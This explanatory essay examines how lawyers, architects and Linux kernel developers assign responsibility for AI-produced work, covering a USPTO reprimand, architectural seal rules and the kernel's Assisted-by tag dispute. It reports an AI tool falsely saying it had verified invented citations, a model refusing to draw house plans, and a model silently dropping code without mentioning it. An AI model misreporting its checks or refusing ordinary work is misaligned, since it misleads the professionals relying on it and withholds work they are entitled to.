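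The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which brings together the US licensing boards, has adopted its own position statement on AI, according to Evans. In the UK, the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) published one in November 2026. Traviss (2026) writes in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* that it covers AI's opportunities for the sector, along with the risks and safeguards. Most UK engineers need no licence and use no seal, so a British statement cannot rely on responsible charge as the American rules do.

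### An attorney who had a second AI check the first

Case 24-2 is hypothetical, but the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has disciplined a real professional who relied on AI to check AI output. Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney in San Francisco, represented Magpul Industries in a patent lawsuit against Mission First Tactical over ammunition magazines. In such lawsuits, the court decides what disputed terms in the patent mean. Each side proposes definitions and supports them with evidence from the intrinsic record, which is the patent itself and the correspondence with the USPTO that led to it.

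Mitchell's chart defined ten terms. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that the chart contained 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions, two of them real, and 26 to the correspondence, none of them real. Mitchell told the judge in April 2025 that he had used two "top of the line" AI systems. He had uploaded the record to the first and asked it to find supporting passages. He had then asked it to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and to double-check its work, and its output said it had done both. He had given the results to the second system, which missed the errors and, he said, "compounded the problem".

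Mission First Tactical's lawyers noticed problems with two of the terms. Mitchell then reviewed the whole chart, found more problems, and circulated a corrected version the next day. In Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), he took full responsibility, admitted that he had not checked the citations against the source documents as thoroughly as he should have, and asked that any sanction fall on him, not his client. The report maintained that the definitions had a proper basis in the patents and that AI had helped only to assemble the citations. Kline (2026) instead writes in *In re Mitchell* that the first AI tool drafted the definitions.

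The USPTO publicly reprimanded Mitchell in a final order posted on 27 August 2026 (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*). This was a much lighter penalty than the loss of a licence that the Hyatt engineers suffered. The order was the office's first over invented citations to a patent's own record. The office had earlier disciplined another attorney, Anthony Matos, after a filing cited cases that did not exist (USPTO, *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*). IP Ethics Law's *AI discipline* infers that AI was probably involved there too, because the order required Matos to take courses on AI.

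Mitchell could hardly have argued that the profession had no settled standard for AI. USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) records that patent practitioners at a USPTO event in September 2023 acknowledged that people must verify AI output. Separate USPTO guidance on legal proceedings requires practitioners to verify the facts and law in a submission, however they prepared it. That guidance covers papers filed with the office, whereas Mitchell filed his chart in court, but it shows what the office expected of the people it registers.

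Mitchell would easily have passed North Carolina's test of being able to do the work without AI. He had the documents and only 48 citations to look up. Searching the documents for the quoted words would probably have exposed most of the false quotations.

A second check helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through. Two AI systems may share weaknesses because their makers trained them on similar material. A second system that sees only the first one's results, and not the original documents, can judge whether a quotation sounds plausible but not whether it exists. Mitchell's experience is a single failure with the tools of early 2025, so it does not show how often AI checks fail. Software teams also use AI systems to review AI-written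 code, but they can run the code as a further test.

Adding human approvers does not guarantee a real check either. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for the company Lexos had each broken a federal court rule by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two of them had not read the documents. A third had read them without checking the citations, despite having found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case. Like the three firms that stamped the Hyatt shop drawings, the lawyers approved the work without adequately checking it. The court released one lawyer from further sanctions and set the others' penalties according to their roles. A licensing board could similarly hold each engineer who sealed the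 same AI-drafted plans to the full duty but vary the penalty.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* cites researcher Damien Charlotin's database of more than 1,600 cases worldwide in which courts have flagged AI-invented material. Courts are unusually good at exposing such errors because each side's opponent is paid to find fault with its filings and can look up a citation in minutes. Engineering plans seldom get such a hostile reading. Client W noticed the missing safety features, but many clients would not, and an overloaded beam can stand for years before it fails. A lack of complaints about AI-drafted plans would therefore be weak evidence that the plans were sound.

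Mitchell and Engineer A both turned to AI when they were short of human help. Engineer A had lost a reviewer to retirement, and Mitchell admitted he had taken on more work than he could manage alone. Magpul responded by hiring more lawyers. One of them promised the court that the new team would verify everything it submitted.

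## Architects and drawing sets produced by AI

Checking a set of building drawings takes longer than looking up Mitchell's 48 citations, because every sheet has to agree with the others and with the building code. Until recently, architects had little reason to check drawings by AI, because even the strongest models of spring 2026 could produce only crude ones. Gallagher (2026) reported in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* that the drawings improved suddenly that autumn. Gallagher, an architect who has worked in the building industry since the 2000s, had asked 13 models to produce a full set of construction drawings for a house.

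### A test on one simple house

Every model received the same prompt and files. The files included Gallagher's rough sketches of a simple house, which held enough information for an experienced drafter to complete the drawing set. They also included finished construction drawings for a different house, which Gallagher had made several years earlier in the drafting program AutoCAD. The models produced their drawings without drafting software.

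Claude Opus 3, from 2024, refused to draw anything. The models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly produced simple, cartoonish sheets, and no model released before September 2026 could draw the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, produced the best set and was the only model to draw the house's dual-pitch roof correctly. Gallagher judged its final set good enough to obtain a building permit. Grok 4.7 was also released in September but did poorly, especially on the elevations, the drawings of the outside walls.

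Opus 5.5 needed guidance to get that far. Its first draft had errors at the eaves and rakes, the horizontal and sloping edges of the roof. Gallagher sent written comments and two rounds of redlines (corrections marked on the drawings), and the roof edges were right in the final version. Many of the mistakes were ones a talented but inexperienced person might make, and Gallagher found the redlining "surprisingly routine".

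The worst models got no feedback and some others got only a little, so the final sets are not a fair comparison of the models. Opus 5.5 produced the best first draft, but its final set was the joint work of the model and an experienced architect. Someone who could not recognise a badly drawn eave would not have got the same result. Gallagher also designed the house, corrected the drawings and judged them. A building department's plans examiner might have found other faults.

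A simple house is also an easy case legally. A draft model law in the papers of the California Architects Board (2021) would require no architect's licence for work on detached one- and two-family houses. In a state with that exemption, Gallagher's house would not need an architect's seal. The rules on sealing matter more for schools and apartment blocks, and this test does not show how well a model would draw those.

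Companies are nevertheless selling complete drawing sets produced by AI. The Ukrainian news report *Новий стартап зі штучним інтелектом може створювати креслення* (Сизов, 2026) describes Blueprints AI, a Californian startup that offers permit-ready drawings within minutes from a sketch or PDF. Its founder, Al Dram, says architects spend about 80% of their time drafting and 20% designing, and wants to reverse those shares.

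### When an architect may seal work prepared by others

Each US state licenses its own architects. The state boards belong to the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which publishes model laws and rules for them to adopt or adapt. The central requirement is responsible control, the architect's counterpart to the engineer's responsible charge.

Under the model law on seals, which O'Beirne (2024) quotes in *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 3*, an architect who seals a document represents that he or she was in responsible control of its content "during its preparation" and applied the professional standard of care. The seal goes on every drawing sheet and on the cover of the specifications, the written requirements for materials and workmanship. A building permit is invalid if the documents it is based on do not conform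 to the law, so an improper seal can hurt the client as well as the architect.

NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023) includes the model regulation on whose work an architect may seal. It allows:

- work the architect prepared;
- work by individuals under the architect's responsible control;
- another architect's work, if the sealing architect reviewed it and either coordinated its preparation or integrated it into his or her own documents;
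- standard designs for repeated buildings by an architect licensed elsewhere in the US, once the sealing architect has modified them to meet local requirements;
- work that the law does not require an architect to seal.

NCARB's *Model Rules of Conduct* (2018) also lets an architect incorporate information from manufacturers, contractors and consultants after reviewing it, if the architect can reasonably trust its accuracy. This provision is better suited to details such as a manufacturer's window dimensions than to a drawing set for a whole building.

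An AI model is neither an individual nor a licensed architect, so it does not fit the categories for other people's work. State rules have similar wording. New York's sealing statute, as O'Beirne quotes it, covers drawings by the architect or by a "subordinate employed under his supervision". The Code of Maine Rules' *Sealing of Technical Submissions Prepared in the Absence of Direct Knowledge/Involvement* restricts sealing work prepared by "another person".

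The remaining option is to treat AI drawings as the architect's own work, as architects already do with drawings made in AutoCAD. The comparison is imperfect because AutoCAD draws the line an architect asks for, while a model given a rough sketch of a roof also has to work out how to build the roof's edge.

Under the model regulation, an architect who integrates another architect's work must keep records showing the nature and extent of the review. That duty does not cover drawings from an AI model, even though they may need a closer review than a licensed colleague's.

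### Whether a set that arrives complete can qualify

The words "during its preparation" suit an office where a junior draws for weeks and an architect checks the work regularly. According to a reply to daniel.winstead in *Responsible Control*, a thread on a forum for people taking the licensing exam, an architect who sketches, redlines and directs the designers is in responsible control even without drawing any of the set, but one who only reviews a set that the office spent two months preparing is not, because other people made the decisions. This is the usual understanding, and although the forum has no legal authority, several states have written the same idea into their rules.

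The Rhode Island Board of Examination and Registration of Architects excludes most review or correction of documents "after they have been prepared by others", on the grounds that the reviewer lacked control and detailed knowledge of the content during preparation. The Code of Maryland Regulations defines approval as control during preparation together with a substantive review and the authority to make revisions. The California Business and Professions Code requires the amount of control that architects ordinarily exercise during preparation. California's control requirement could loosen if most architects began accepting complete AI drafts, though they would still have to meet the required standard of care.

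It makes more sense for "preparation" to cover the whole period from the first sketch to the sealed sheet, since a draft is not ready for the authorities until the architect has finished revising it. If it meant only the minutes in which the model runs, hardly any AI-drawn set could qualify, because an architect cannot supervise drawing at that speed. Gallagher's procedure would probably qualify under the broader definition, because Gallagher settled the design in the sketches, supplied an example of the expected drawings and corrected the drafts more than once.

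But the longer period creates a loophole. An architect could buy a finished set from a stranger, mark a few corrections and count this as part of the preparation. Rhode Island's rule forbids this. The reason for the rule applies equally to a set that an AI model produced from one line of instructions, whether or not "others" includes machines, because in both cases the architect sees the decisions only after someone or something else has made them.

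The deciding factor should therefore be how many of the important decisions the architect made or directed before the drawings were complete. An architect who has fixed the exits, stair widths and fire-resistant walls of an apartment block can check each sheet against those choices. If the architect asks only for "a code-compliant apartment block", the model makes the choices, and the architect has to work out whether each one is sound. Settling the layout first, as Engineer A could have done, would lose some of the speed that makes a complete set attractive.

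NCARB's definition of responsible control has shifted from involvement towards authority. Since June 2022 it has defined the term as responsibility for exercising "ultimate authority" over the design and technical decisions, with "the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. This fits AI drafting more easily, because an architect can delegate decisions and keep the final say. But, like North Carolina's reproduction requirement, it partly concerns an ability that the architect may not use. The clause on seals also still refers to control during preparation, so the difficulty remains.

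Mississippi's architecture board objected in 2023 that "oversee", "delegate" and "integrate" were ambiguous and would make the rule hard to enforce. It proposed an optional footnote for states that wanted stricter wording. Under the footnote, responsible control would require the architect to be involved before the documents were complete, and "mere review" of work by people the architect did not employ would not count. Mississippi, Louisiana, Missouri and Tennessee already had some or all of these criteria. NCARB's directors opposed the footnote 14–0, arguing that it would create two versions of responsible control in one document, reduce flexibility and depart from what most states did. The dispute was about human drafters, but the footnote would also have given boards a clear reason to reject a seal on an AI-drawn set that the architect first saw when it was finished.

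Since 8 June 2026, architects in Mississippi may not delegate "critical decision-making responsibilities" to automated systems, technological tools or AI, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026). This rule fits the problem better than one about timing because it covers who decides. Its effect depends on which decisions count as critical. Positioning a fire exit surely does and choosing the line weight on a drawing surely does not, but detailing a roof edge that could let in water is harder to classify.

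NCARB's conduct rules, like North Carolina's for engineers, apply to more people than the one who seals the drawings. Under their guiding principles, any architect in charge of a firm's architectural practice, alone or with others, violates the rules if the firm does. A partner who demanded that an employee seal unchecked drawings could therefore face discipline along with the employee who sealed them.

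### What the professional bodies ask for

Niland (2024) reported in *NCARB releases statement on AI and the future of the architectural profession* that NCARB's directors issued a statement on AI in October 2024. The text is in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. The statement followed a workshop at which 150 members of licensing boards disagreed about how regulators should deal with AI but came close to consensus on several points. They thought regulators should not limit technology that helps architects protect the public, and that NCARB had neither the mission nor the expertise to judge particular tools.

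The American Institute of Architects (AIA), a professional association, gave more practical advice in its *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025). The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada set out principles in a statement (RAIC, 2026) and promised further guidance.

| Statement | Responsibility and checking | Disclosure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
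| NCARB, 2024 | The architect stays in responsible control and accountable for everything under the seal | NCARB will study whether, when and how to declare AI use | Whether the definition of responsible control suits AI |
| AIA, 2025 | Qualified professionals review and validate all AI output | Firms tell clients and stakeholders when and how they use AI | How thorough the review must be, and whether trivial uses count |
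| RAIC, 2026 | Architects verify AI content before relying on it | Architects are transparent where AI "meaningfully contributes" to professional outputs | What counts as meaningful, and whom to tell |

Under the AIA's guidance, a firm with a set like Gallagher's would tell the client that a model drew it, have a qualified professional validate it, and make someone responsible for overseeing the tool. The RAIC's principles would lead to much the same result, since a model that draws the whole set has contributed meaningfully. The two differ more on small tasks. Read literally, the AIA's guidance requires the firm to have a professional validate fifty quick façade studies that nobody intends to build, and to disclose the AI's part in making them. Under the RAIC's wording, the architect would not have to mention a minor use, but would have to decide what is minor.

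The AIA asks architects to disclose more than NSPE's ethics board asked of engineers, who have to tell a client about AI use only if the contract requires it. On one building, the client might therefore be told about AI use in the floor plans but not in the structural drawings. Firms could avoid this by following the AIA's guidance to set expectations for their subconsultants, including disclosure of AI-assisted work, and to consider putting such terms in their agreements.

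Neither the AIA nor the RAIC grants licences, so the unsettled definition of responsible control matters more to an architect facing discipline. NCARB promised in 2024 to reassess the definition. In a survey after a webinar, it asked architects whether the current definition "adequately allows" them to use AI, and whether AI would change their accountability. But the three resolutions its directors drafted in January 2026 for that June's annual meeting did not address responsible control. They dealt with recognizing British architects, tidying old policies, and certifying architects who had passed older exams, according to papers in the California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026). The California board was still gathering advice. In November 2025 it had invited Brian Soublet, a former chief counsel of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, to talk about regulating emerging technologies.

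In Britain, the Architects Registration Board must by law publish a code of conduct for architects. Designing Buildings' *New Architects Code of Conduct and Practice comes into effect* dates the current code, which replaced one from 2017, from 1 September 2025. British architects, like most British engineers, use no seal, so a complaint about a drawing set produced by AI would depend on the architect's conduct and contract. The board also consulted on guidance about complaints, terms of engagement and professional indemnity insurance, which could all matter if such a set were faulty.

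Professional indemnity insurance, called professional liability insurance in the US, pays claims arising from an architect's mistakes. The AIA's guidance does not mention it, but a firm that relies on AI drafts needs to know whether its policy covers them. If the policy excluded AI-assisted work, the firm would still be responsible for the drawings and would have to pay for any damage itself. A firm whose policy required a human check might have to prove after a loss that someone had done it.

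### Credit for the drawings

The profession's disciplinary rules deal with credit mainly by forbidding exaggeration. Under NCARB's conduct rules, an architect must not "misrepresent or overstate" the scope of their responsibility for work they claim credit for. Rhode Island's version requires architects to represent that scope accurately to clients and employers. Neither rule requires an architect to name everyone who contributed. NCARB intended its rules to protect the public, not to advance the profession's interests, so a junior designer whose name is missing from a project has no claim under NCARB's rule unless someone else overstated their own part.

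The rules fit AI drafting awkwardly because they tie credit to responsibility. An architect who properly seals an AI-drawn set can truthfully claim responsibility for every sheet, but claiming to have drawn the sheets would be false and would break a separate rule against misleading statements. The ordinary portfolio caption falls between these two claims. It gives a building's name and the architect's, and most viewers would take it as a claim to the design. That claim would be fair in Gallagher's case, since the sketches came first, but less fair for an architect who chose the best of several buildings proposed by an AI model.

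The models in Gallagher's test also had a finished drawing set to follow, so some credit for the result may belong to the person who drew that set, in this case Gallagher. In a large office, that person might be a former employee, whose way of laying out a sheet or detailing a window could reappear in new projects without anyone mentioning it. The RAIC asks architects to respect authorship when they use AI, and AIA's *Position Statement* lists authorship among its concerns, but neither explains what a firm owes to the person who drew a reference set.

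Credit also affects fees. The AIA wants firms to charge for outcomes and expertise instead of hours, so that the savings from AI go to architects rather than to software companies or clients seeking lower fees. Its guidance on disclosure makes that harder, because a client who learns that a model drew the set in an afternoon may reasonably ask why the fee has not fallen. The firm's best answer is that the client is paying for the design, the checking and the acceptance of responsibility, but this is convincing only if the firm did check the drawings.

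Credit for work has a formal use for people who are not yet licensed. Candidates must gain practical experience, and a supervising architect has to confirm it. NCARB's rules forbid architects from knowingly signing a verification that contains false or misleading information. If a candidate prompts a model for a drawing set and passes it on, the supervisor has to decide what experience the candidate has gained. The candidate may have learned to describe a building clearly without learning how a roof edge is assembled.

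The AIA's position statement warns of risks to early-career architects if firms do not redesign mentorship and training, and the RAIC wants interns to keep developing their own judgment. Gallagher could correct Opus 5.5's eaves because of years of drafting and building experience. Architects who start their careers by supervising models will need another way to gain that knowledge before they can be trusted to approve the drawings.

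## The Linux kernel's rules on signing and labelling AI-written code

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must include a named person's sign-off, even though programmers need no licence and have no professional seal. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. A maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, reviews each patch and passes the good ones on towards Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who merges them into the main code. In 2025 and 2026 the project wrote rules for patches made with AI, and its developers argued in public over whether contributors should have to label these patches.

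### Levin's patch

The argument began with a small patch in Linux 6.15 credited to the kernel developer Sasha Levin. In June 2025 Levin told a conference that a large language model (LLM) had written all of it, including the description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch. Corbet (2025) reported the talk for the Linux news site LWN in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*.

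The patch changed the kernel's tracing code, which records what the kernel is doing. This code stored its events in a hash table, which sorts entries into buckets so they can be found quickly. The patch switched the table to a different set of functions. The new functions take the number of buckets as an exponent of two, so the model replaced 128 with 7, because 2⁷ = 128. It also removed a step that the new functions made unnecessary.

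But the model also dropped the old table's performance hint, `__read_mostly`, which groups data that the kernel often reads but seldom changes. The description did not mention the removal. The slip was harmless, and one reader of Corbet's article thought the code might even be better without the hint.

Steve Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, learned of its origin from that article. In the comments, he wrote that the patch had looked like the output of some kind of script, and that he should have asked. He said he missed that the hint had been removed because he thought Levin had written the patch and would have mentioned removing it. If he had known where the patch came from, he would have examined it more closely.

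Levin replied that developers had submitted tool-made patches for over a decade without a special label. Rostedt answered that developers normally named the tool in the patch description. For patches made with Coccinelle, a program that applies the same edit throughout a codebase, he also included the script so that others could check it.

Rostedt had assumed a particular kind of care because of Levin's name, which is a good reason to disclose AI use even when the submitter has checked the work. Rostedt's belief that he would have caught the slip is less certain, because Levin missed it despite having written the hash-table functions and knowing that a model had written the patch.

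### What a sign-off certifies

A contributor signs a patch by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to the end of its description. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which has four clauses. A contributor must meet one of the first three and accept the fourth:

- (a) The contributor created the patch, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
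- (b) The patch is based on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and the contributor has the right to submit it with any modifications.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the patch to the contributor, who has not modified it.
- (d) The contributor understands that the patch and the record of it, including the sign-off, are public and that the project may keep them indefinitely.

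A signer therefore need not be the author. Unlike an engineer's seal, which is a statement about the soundness of a design, the certificate covers only where code came from and who may use it. No clause addresses whether the code works or whether the signer understands it.

Some readers of Corbet's article argued that nobody could truthfully sign for a model's output. In their view, (a) fails because the submitter did not write it. (b) fails because the submitter does not know which earlier works it draws on or what licences they have, and (c) fails because a model is not a person and cannot certify anything.

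The objection is strongest for a patch like Levin's, in which the model wrote every line. A developer who rewrites part of a model's draft has created the patch "in part", but clause (a) also requires the right to submit the rest. Other readers replied that models usually learn from code without copying it, as people do. Most output is not copied, but models have reproduced existing code. One commenter gave the example of `Q_rsqrt`, a famous routine from the game Quake III Arena.

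Levin answered that the sign-off exists for this purpose, as Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. The submitter vouches for the patch and must be sure of the legal ground before signing, as with any other patch. Levin also pointed to Linux Foundation guidance that developers should make sure the tool's terms do not restrict its output and the output contains no one else's copyrighted material. Michal Hocko, another developer, called the guidance "quite vague" and asked how maintainers could know whether a submitter had met it.

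This reply determines who bears the risk but does not help that person assess it. Corbet noted that submitters are unlikely to be better judges of copyright than maintainers. A developer can test whether code works but cannot compare it with all the model's training data. Levin had admitted in June that he had not really thought about licensing and assumed he was free to use what a model produced. It is fair to hold a developer responsible for that risk if they chose to take it, as the driver with epilepsy did.

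### Generated-by, Co-developed-by and Assisted-by

Kernel developers record who did what on a patch in tags, which are short standard lines at the end of the patch's description. In the summer of 2025, they considered three tags for AI.

David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag for patches made by any tool, including Coccinelle. The tag described Levin's patch accurately, but it would have been misleading on a patch that a developer wrote and a model only corrected.

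Levin proposed crediting LLMs with the "Co-developed-by" tag, which already existed for human co-authors. A co-developer normally has to sign off too, but Levin specified that an LLM must not. The model would have been credited as a co-author without taking on the duties that normally come with it. When Levin tried the tag on a patch, Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, responded with amusement.

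David Hildenbrand then suggested "Assisted-by", which Konstantin Ryabitsev also favoured. The tag implies that the author is human and the AI helped. It can go on almost any patch, so it gives little information. A patch written entirely by a model would have the same tag as one for which a model wrote only the tests.

The developers also had to decide how much AI help should require a tag. Levin asked whether code completion counted, and Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure "if AI creates any algorithm for you".

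Some developers did not want a permanent tag. Ryabitsev thought the information belonged in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. Jakub Kicinski argued that it mattered only during review, and that leaving it in the kernel's history was "just free advertising". Others wanted a lasting record. Kees Cook noted that developers might one day need to find every patch made with a particular tool, Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs that a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart thought tags would help trace copyright problems.

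### The rules in Linux 7.0

Leading maintainers discussed the question at their annual summit in December 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* dates Levin's text to 23 December 2025 and Torvalds's merge of it for Linux 7.0 to 10 February 2026.

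*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, states that AI agents "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by tag, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Patches made with AI help should also have an Assisted-by tag with the tool's name and model version, such as "Claude:claude-3-opus". The tag does not need to mention ordinary tools such as text editors and compilers.

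These rules require more of a signer than the certificate does, since they cover the code itself as well as its origin. They are still looser than the rules on an engineer's seal, because a developer may have a model write a complete patch and first see the code when it is finished. NSPE's definition of responsible charge would exclude this. A kernel maintainer also reviews the patch after the submitter does and can question the signer, as a further safeguard. Al Viro, a long-standing developer, had insisted that every patch have "somebody able to handle active questioning". Hildenbrand feared that some contributors would pass such questions to the model.

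Contributors hold no professional licence that the project could revoke, so its main sanction is to stop accepting their work. One commenter on Corbet's first article recalled that kernel developers had banned a whole university over deliberately bad patches.

Torvalds had wanted a more limited rule. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes a November 2025 message in which he wrote that the rule should "not aim to treat AI as anything special at all". In January he argued that documentation would not stop poor AI-written patches, because the people who send such patches do not label them.

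### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner objected to naming models, complaining in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) that the kernel's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He asked what anyone gained from the details and whether someone planned to publish statistics on the most popular model. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, since few people outside the core developers followed the existing one. As a compromise he proposed "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still alert reviewers who wanted to take special care.

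Jeff Layton went further the next day with a patch to remove the requirement. Koolstra (2026), in a reply on the mailing list, reproduces Layton's three reasons and the answers from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases. Layton argued that many contributors ignored the rule, and Kroah-Hartman answered that maintainers should get people to follow it. Layton also objected that the tag advertised proprietary products, and Kroah-Hartman replied that contributors who disliked this could make up a name. Layton's third reason was that nobody had explained the purpose of collecting the information. Kroah-Hartman answered that he wanted to know when someone had used an LLM.

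Pressed for his reasons, Kroah-Hartman wrote in Greg KH (2026), *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, that he used the tag to decide "how do I review this patch", because he evaluated AI-assisted work differently. He did not care about statistics. Pinchart also used the information to decide how and how soon to review a patch, but he did not need it in a tag as long as the submitter provided it in readable form.

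Hildenbrand (2026) found the tag of little use even for this purpose. He wrote in the same thread that he could not tell whether a submitter had used an LLM if the tag was missing, or how they had used it if the tag was there. Another participant asked what level of help called for a tag, listing possibilities that began with a patch produced from a single prompt. Vlastimil Babka thought disclosure was impossible to enforce because people could deny using AI (exchange in Stoakes, 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*).

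Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), replying to Kroah-Hartman and others, saw no more reason to list an LLM than a compiler or a search engine. Instead, he proposed rejecting any non-trivial patch unless a human had written it or had reviewed and modified it, and requiring submitters to understand exactly what their patches did. He also considered bad AI-written patches easy to recognise by their florid descriptions, useless comments and needless rewrites. Those signs would not have helped identify Levin's patch, which was short and tidy.

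In the same thread, Theodore Ts'o pointed out a practical problem with naming models, since some developers might be using unreleased ones whose names were not public. Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that refused to let the name appear, while some people wanted to show it off.

### Credit, warning and data

The developers disagreed partly because they wanted to use the same tag for different purposes. An Assisted-by tag can credit a contribution, warn a reviewer, or supply data for later study, and each use requires different information.

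| Use | What the tag must contain | When people need it | Effect of shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The name of whoever or whatever helped | Permanently | No product gets credit |
| Warning | Whether AI helped, and preferably how | During review | The basic warning remains |
| Data | The tool and model version, on nearly every patch that AI helped with | Permanently, in searchable form | Nobody can search by model |

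Brauner's complaint was about credit. A tag that names a product benefits the company that sells it and may also reduce the credit that the human submitter receives. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), some contributors knew the rule but kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought that many were ashamed to admit using AI. Experiments could test whether disclosure actually lowers people's esteem for an engineer.

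Kroah-Hartman wanted a warning, which helps even if only some contributors give it, as long as reviewers do not review less carefully when it is missing. Rostedt's experience supports this, but it is one maintainer's account of what he would have done, which is weaker evidence than measurements of reviewers' behaviour.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, argued in a reply to Brauner that the project should enforce the rule or drop it. He counted 706 changes tagged as AI-assisted in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. By the seventh test release of Linux 7.3, the count was 1,884 out of 18,533, or about 10%. Nobody could tell whether the share had risen because contributors were using AI more or because they were labelling it more often.

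In September, Torvalds jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could settle whether AI was responsible. The tag could do this only if contributors used it. If AI had helped with half of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, for example, about 7,380 of the 16,649 untagged changes (44%) would have been AI-assisted. Anyone comparing bugs in tagged and untagged code would then have been comparing AI-assisted code with a mixture of assisted and unassisted code.

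Corbet circulated a revised version of Brauner's patch on 22 July in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Corbet, 2026). He was nervous about setting policy without a consensus and asked the project's technical advisory board for its views. He also said that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter form would end the practice. A tag may already have alerted the reviewer before it is stripped, but anyone who later searches the kernel's history will not find it.

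Ryabitsev suggested an addition that would have met Hildenbrand's objection. A tag such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" would show how the developer had used the model without naming it. Ryabitsev did not ask for this in the revision under discussion, and the simpler form went ahead and was in use by October. A later version of the Linux kernel documentation has the new wording and a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce a bug, fix it and test the fix, but it must leave the sign-off to a human and never send anything itself.

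### The decision to drop the label

On 8 October 2026, about 30 developers at that year's summit in Prague agreed to stop requiring even the shorter tag. The next day Levin, who had written the original rule, posted a patch to remove it.

The main reason was that so few contributors complied. Linux Stans reports that Dave Airlie, who maintains graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using LLMs. His guess was about contributors rather than patches, but it suggests that reviewers could conclude little from a missing tag. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed "Not-assisted-by" instead, and Arnd Bergmann said this would help him decide whom to spend time helping. That tag would let contributors claim credit for unaided work, but it would be just as hard to verify.

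Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Pinchart disagreed, arguing that the kernel still needed clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds told him to stop using compilers and write in assembly language, the low-level code that compilers produce. He added that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools and that developers should understand what they submit, however they made it.

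Pinchart had asked for disclosure, not a ban, so Torvalds was partly answering a different argument. The comparison with compilers is also weak. A programmer submits source code, which a compiler translates predictably, so reviewers can read what the programmer wrote and seldom need to check the result. With an LLM, the programmer writes a prompt that reviewers do not normally see, and they review the model's output. Torvalds's insistence that programmers understand the code they submit is more defensible, because a maintainer can test understanding by asking questions, whereas nobody can reliably detect an omitted tag.

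Maintainers at the summit still wanted contributors to disclose how they had made a patch, and suggested explaining it in the cover letter. Ryabitsev and Kicinski had proposed something similar in August 2025. This approach keeps the warning, allows more detail than a tag, and removes the credit from the permanent history.

The drawback is a loss of data. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from LLM-written code. It also raises a concern about the kernel's open-source licence, which depends on copyright. The objection about defects is fair but slightly overstated. The mailing lists are public, and a change in the kernel's history can include the identifier of the email that delivered it, as the change that added Levin's original rules did. An investigator could therefore trace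 some changes back to their cover letters, but would have to read free text instead of searching for one standard tag. Contributors who would omit the tag to hide their use of AI could also leave it out of the letter.

On 16 October, Linuxiac noted that the project had not yet merged Levin's patch to remove the requirement to declare AI-generated code. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) treated the change as complete the next day, but Antipov's *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* (2026) still used the future tense on 26 October. The patch keeps the sign-off and the submitter's full responsibility.

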